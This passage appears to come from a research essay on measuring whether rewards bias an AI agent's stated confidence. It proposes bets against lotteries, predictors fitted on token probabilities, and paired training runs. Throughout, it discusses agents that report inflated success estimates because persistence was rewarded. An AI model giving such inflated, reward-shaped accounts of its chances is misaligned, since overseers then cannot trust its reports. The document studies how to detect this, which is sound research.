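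Even if changing the reward described in a prompt doesn't change a model's estimates, rewards in training could still have biased them, because the model may not respond to rewards described in prompts. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten language models the materials from four political experiments with 8,558 human participants. Some of the instructions had pushed people toward their party's position, for example by telling them that they would have to justify their party loyalty. The models' opinions didn't follow the human pattern. Most of the models were small, and several refused to answer so often that the researchers excluded them from many comparisons. But the study suggests that instructions which motivate people may not have the same effect on language models.

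### Comparing statements with bets

An agent that says it has a 70% chance of completing a task may not act on that estimate. Researchers can check by letting it choose between winning a prize if it completes the task and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning the same prize, such as 50%. If the agent acts on its 70% estimate, it should choose the task. Choosing the lottery implies an estimate below 50%, and the reward may have inflated what the agent says without changing what it expects. Drobner and Goerg used this kind of choice to measure people's beliefs because it works whether or not a person likes taking risks. Accept-or-decline decisions, like the contracts in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, are simpler but depend on attitudes to risk.

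Optimistic people often act as if they believe their predictions. Simmons and Massey describe a 2008 study by Williams and Gilovich in which participants were as willing to bet on their own optimistic predictions as on gambles with equally good odds. Möbius and colleagues randomly varied people's beliefs about their ability and found that this affected whether they entered a competition. The effect was similar for more biased and less biased people, which suggests that people can't set their biases aside when making decisions.

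Bets can also suggest a false belief where there is none. An agent that has learned to attempt every task might, out of habit, choose the task over a 50% lottery even if it estimates its chance of success at 20%. To avoid this, researchers could have the agent bet on whether another copy of itself will succeed, so that it doesn't have to do the task to win the bet. They should also ask different copies for the estimate and the bet, because a single agent may choose its bet to match the estimate it has just stated.

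### Looking for a better estimate inside the agent

The classifier that Damani and colleagues trained on a model's internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) did something similar for whole tasks in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. They used the probability the model assigned to each word, or part of a word, as it wrote to calculate 48 features of each attempt, such as how the model's certainty changed between steps. They then fitted a simple formula to those features to predict success. The probabilities are outputs of the model, so they reveal its workings less directly than internal activity does.

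| Questions | Calibration error, stated / predicted | AUROC, stated / predicted |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.12 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| GPQA (expert-level questions) | 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.59 / 0.71 |
| HLE (very hard questions) | 0.66 / 0.03 | 0.61 / 0.64 |

On the hardest questions, the calibration error almost disappeared but AUROC hardly changed. Most of the gain there came from lowering the confidence estimates, as it did when GPT's reviewer looked for bugs. On the other two sets, the formula was also noticeably better at telling successful attempts from failed ones.

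A gap between the stated estimate and the predicted one doesn't show that the agent knew better. The researchers fitted the formula to hundreds of attempts they had already marked as successes or failures, and the agent had no such record. Some of the features, such as the number of steps, are visible to anyone watching. If long attempts usually fail, an observer could learn to predict failure from the step count without finding any hidden belief.

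The comparison is more useful when researchers also change the reward. They could fit a predictor on tasks where attempting earns nothing, then apply it to both versions of the invented example. If the agent's stated estimate rises from 55% to 70% but the predictor gives about 40% in both versions, the reward has probably changed what the agent reports more than how it assesses the task. If the predicted chance also rises while the success rate stays at 35%, the reward may have changed the agent's assessment. Or the agent may be writing in a more assured style, which raises the predicted chance even though success is no more likely.

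### Training copies that differ in one reward

To test whether training created a lasting bias, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, giving only one copy extra reward for persisting. They would then remove all mention of rewards and ask both copies to predict how many new tasks they will complete before attempting them. Suppose the ordinary copy predicts 50% and completes 35%, while the persistent copy predicts 65% and completes 45%. The persistent copy's prediction is 15 points higher, but its success rate is also 10 points higher, so it overestimates itself by only 5 points more than the ordinary copy does.

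Two copies can also diverge by chance, even with identical rewards. The researchers would therefore need to compare several pairs and find a difference clearly larger than the variation between copies trained the same way.

A harder problem is that the persistent copy, by continuing, learns that some tasks which look hopeless after an hour turn out well after three. It might reasonably become more optimistic, and then too optimistic about new tasks where such recoveries are rarer. That would be an ordinary error in generalising from experience. The researchers could reduce this difference in experience by training both copies on the same set of completed attempts and changing only how much reward each attempt earned.

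If persistence training improves the agent's skill, it also becomes harder to interpret comparisons of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues describe a measure from psychology, the M-ratio, that adjusts for skill by dividing discrimination by task performance.

Researchers could give a third copy the reward for persisting but also penalize it for inaccurate estimates. If it persisted as long as the second copy and completed as many tasks, but stated its chances accurately, the inflated estimates would have been unnecessary. If it gave up sooner, the researchers would need to check whether any of the tasks it abandoned were still worth continuing.
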